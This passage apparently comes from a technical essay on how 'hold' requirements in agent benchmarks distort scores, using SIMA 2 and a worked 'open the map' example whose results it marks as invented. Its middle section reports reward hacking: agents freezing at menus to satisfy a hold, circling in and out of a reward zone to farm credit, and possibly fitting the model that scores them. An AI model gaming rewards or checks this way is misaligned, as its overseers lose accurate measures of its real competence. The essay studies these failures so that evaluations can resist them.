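A persistence requirement inside a time limit can distort comparisons between agents and people. When human players ran out of time on SIMA 2's tasks, it was mainly because they were slow to start paying attention, the system lagged, or the controls required precise movements. Suppose people take between two and ten seconds to complete a task, with times spread evenly, and the limit is ten seconds. They all pass if success counts when first detected. If the result must also hold for three seconds within the limit, only those who finish within seven seconds pass, or about 63%. An agent that always takes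 four seconds passes under either rule. The hold therefore creates a gap between the agent and the people, even though the people may be just as willing to leave the result alone.

The designer can avoid this by applying the limit to the start of the hold. An attempt that reaches the goal by ten seconds then gets three more seconds for the check.

A persistence requirement can also reject good attempts if its timer starts too early. *Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory* (2026) tested a two-armed robot that passes a cube from its right gripper to its left. A stricter test generally required the left gripper to hold the cube for half a second, without the right gripper touching it, within two seconds after the benchmark first recorded success. With one version of the policy, 183 attempts that the benchmark had counted as successes failed the stricter test. Many of these handovers were slow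 rather than unsuccessful, since in 120 of them the robot still held the cube ten seconds later.

The researchers therefore added a test that let the policy continue for a fixed time and required a hold throughout the last half-second. Waiting five seconds gave the same verdict as waiting ten in 99.5% of episodes. A designer can use the same comparison to set the wait. If doubling it changes almost no verdicts, a longer wait is probably unnecessary.

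### A hold that nobody mentioned

A persistence requirement may also fail a competent player who moves straight on to the next step. In the SIMA Team's multi-step tasks, the agent received each instruction after completing the previous one, while human players received all the steps at once and had to complete them one at a time, in order. A player who opened the map and immediately started the next step would be following those directions, but would fail if the map had to stay open for several seconds. The same requirement is easier for the agent to meet because it has no next instruction to act on yet.

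Unstated requirements have affected other robot benchmarks. In RoboTwin 2.0, 11 defects caused correct work to be rejected, and Song and colleagues traced five of them to requirements the instruction did not state. Chen and colleagues audited 645 failed attempts by GPT-6 Astra and found that 574 were affected by rules or thresholds that were not fully disclosed. They kept those failures in the scores but cautioned that they do not measure only the agent's reasoning or control. The undisclosed details included contact thresholds and joint-speed margins, so the audit does not show how many failures an unannounced hold would cause.

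Telling agents to "open the map and keep it open for five seconds" would make the test fairer but change what it measures. The SIMA Team wants to know whether an agent pauses because it considers the task complete, and an agent given this instruction might simply be counting. A compromise is to give people and agents the same general rule, such as "when you have finished, wait for the next instruction", so they know to wait but still have to recognise when they have finished.

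### When the same check becomes a reward

Training an agent on a hold can weaken the hold as a test. In the earlier example, a three-second hold cut the pass rate of an agent that pressed random keys from 98% to 18%. Suppose training teaches this agent only to stop pressing keys whenever the map's title appears. Its first visit to the map now lasts as long as the hold requires. If that visit starts early enough, the agent again passes about 98% of attempts, even though its behavior still doesn't depend on the instruction.

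Reinforcement learning could produce this habit because it earns reward. An agent that freezes at every menu loses three seconds at each wrong one, but with a 30-second limit it can freeze at several wrong menus and still reach the right one. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) would classify this as reward hacking, in which an agent obtains a reward in an effective but unintended way. Here, the agent satisfies the scoring rule without serving the goal behind it.

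The closest documented cases to an agent freezing to satisfy a hold involve rewards that add up over time. *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023) trained an agent to find dangerous situations involving a mobile robot. Because the rewards for each moment added up, the agent kept creating medium-risk situations instead of looking for the most dangerous ones. The researchers first ended attempts when the agent lingered in a laser-scanner zone without causing a collision, which reduced the problem but did not remove it. They then rewarded only the riskiest moment of each attempt, and did not see the behavior again in their test runs.

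That solution scores an attempt by its maximum, as first detection does. In an evaluation, this gives too much credit for accidental successes, but here it removed the incentive to linger. The equivalent for a hold is a single reward when the hold is complete, with no reward for each second the map stays open.

Partial credit can also lead agents to collect rewards instead of finishing the task. *OVRL-V2* (2023) examines an earlier reward for agents that navigate to a place shown in a picture. Agents earned a reward for turning towards the goal when they were within a certain radius of it. They learned to enter this circle facing away, turn towards the goal, leave, turn around outside, where this carried no penalty, and then repeat the process to collect more reward.

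An agent could exploit a hold in the same way if it earned partial credit for each second the map stayed open. It could close the map just before the hold was complete, reopen it and earn the same credit again. The standard remedy is to assign a value to each state and reward only the change in value, so that leaving a state and returning to it earns nothing overall. With a hold, that means taking back the partial credit when the counter resets.

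Developers can also penalise idleness, but they have to be careful about when. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), which trains command-line agents, deducts reward for commands that only wait, such as a timed sleep, and for steps without an action, except the last step. It gives no reward for avoiding these behaviours, so that agents can't exploit the rule. In a game, a small penalty for idling while the success condition is false would discourage an agent from freezing at the wrong menu, but it would also penalise an agent that was sensibly waiting for a door to open. Developers could also include training tasks that begin with the map open and ask for the inventory, because an agent that froze at the map would then get no reward.

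The Gemini model that scores SIMA 2's practice attempts in new games also considers unnecessary actions. An agent that opens three wrong menus before reaching the map should therefore lose points, even if it then leaves the map open. The SIMA Team adjusted the model's scoring instructions so that its scores would match human preferences between pairs of attempts in a small set of recordings.

SIMA 2 initially reached the success threshold on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks in the game ASKA. After repeated training, it reached the threshold on all of them, and its average score eventually exceeded that of experienced human players. However, the same Gemini-based model provided both the training rewards and these scores, so some of the gain could come from learning what that model scores highly. A separate test gives better evidence of real improvement. After SIMA 2 had also trained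 on tasks that Gemini proposed, people gave it instructions in the game, and it progressed much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

### Setting the hold for "open the map"

The following procedure chooses a hold time for one task. All the results for the map are invented.

Whether to use a persistence requirement depends on whether the result has to last. One suits this task because the agent has to leave the map open. A task such as "jump" would instead need a test that checks whether the event happened.

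The success condition also has to be right, because a persistence requirement does not correct a wrong one. *PermVLA* (2026) describes a LIBERO task in which a robot turns on a stove and puts a pot on it. The check does not require the pot to be upright, so a pot lying on its side passes, and it would probably still pass if the condition had to hold for a long time.

To measure how long accidents last, the designer runs 200 attempts by an agent that presses random keys and 200 by the real agent with other instructions, such as "open the inventory" and "place a waypoint on the map". The second instruction may require opening the map for a few seconds. Each attempt runs to the end, and the program records its longest visit to the map.

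**Choose the shortest hold that rejects enough of them.** Here the designer wants at most 5% of each control group to pass.

| Hold time | Random keys | Other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None (first detection) | 98% | 40% |
| 1 s | 77% | 31% |
| 3 s | 18% | 12% |
| 4 s | 7% | 6% |
| 5 s | 3% | 4% |
| 8 s | 0% | 4% |

Five seconds is the shortest hold that meets the target. An eight-second hold doesn't help with the other instructions, probably because the remaining 4% come from attempts in which the agent gets stuck on the map. Those attempts need a different solution. With only 200 attempts, eight passes are compatible with a long-run rate of about 2% to 8%, so a designer who needs to be confident that the rate is below 5% should run more attempts.

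The designer should fix the hold before looking at the real agent's results on "open the map". Otherwise the designer might easily choose, even unintentionally, the hold that gives the best score.

A persistence requirement can be tested on people. For example, 50 people receive only the instruction "open the map", and another 50 also receive the general rule to wait after finishing. In each group, 48 people open the map. With a five-second hold, 15 people pass in the first group and 47 in the second.

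The hold is therefore reasonable, but an unannounced hold would reject more than two-thirds of the people who completed the task. The designer gives the general rule to everyone, including the agent. Because an agent that has been told to wait may also stay longer at the wrong menu, the designer repeats the control runs with the rule included. The results are similar, so the designer keeps the hold at five seconds.

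People and agents have ten seconds to open the map, but the program keeps checking until 15 seconds so that someone who opens it at nine seconds still has enough time to complete the hold.

**Evaluators should check that the code does what the rule says.** A duration given in steps can be misleading. *RoboMorpher* (2026) requires a robot to keep an object lifted for 15 consecutive steps, but its physics simulation runs 250 steps per second, so the required hold is only 0.06 seconds. In the map evaluation, the program reads the screen ten times per second, so it needs 51 true readings in a row to span five seconds.

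The designer tests the program on made-up recordings. A visit of four and a half seconds should fail, one of five and a half seconds should pass, and two separate three-second visits should fail. The designer must then do a complete run with the real agent to confirm that no other component ends the attempt at the first success. Ending the attempt that early prevented a 15-second hold from ever taking effect in the drawer task described earlier. It can also hide an almost immediate failure. In Song and colleagues' example of a toppling stack, the blocks stopped meeting the success condition within 60 milliseconds, but the benchmark had already recorded a success.

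**Report all three rates.** The designer scores the same recordings of the real agent in three ways and publishes the control results beside them:

| Attempts | Map open at least once | Map open for 5 s | Map open at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent told to open the map | 84% | 77% | 71% |
| Agent with other instructions | 40% | 4% | 3% |
| Random keys | 98% | 3% | 10% |

The random agent passes the final-state rule more often than the five-second hold because the map is open about 10% of the time, usually only briefly. For the agent told to open the map, the 7-point drop from the first column to the second comes from attempts in which it never kept the map open for five seconds. The lower final-state rate means it sometimes closed the map after completing the hold, which is not necessarily a mistake when the instruction was only to open it. Publishing the hold time and sampling rate as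 well lets readers compare the agent with results from a benchmark that uses any of the three rules.
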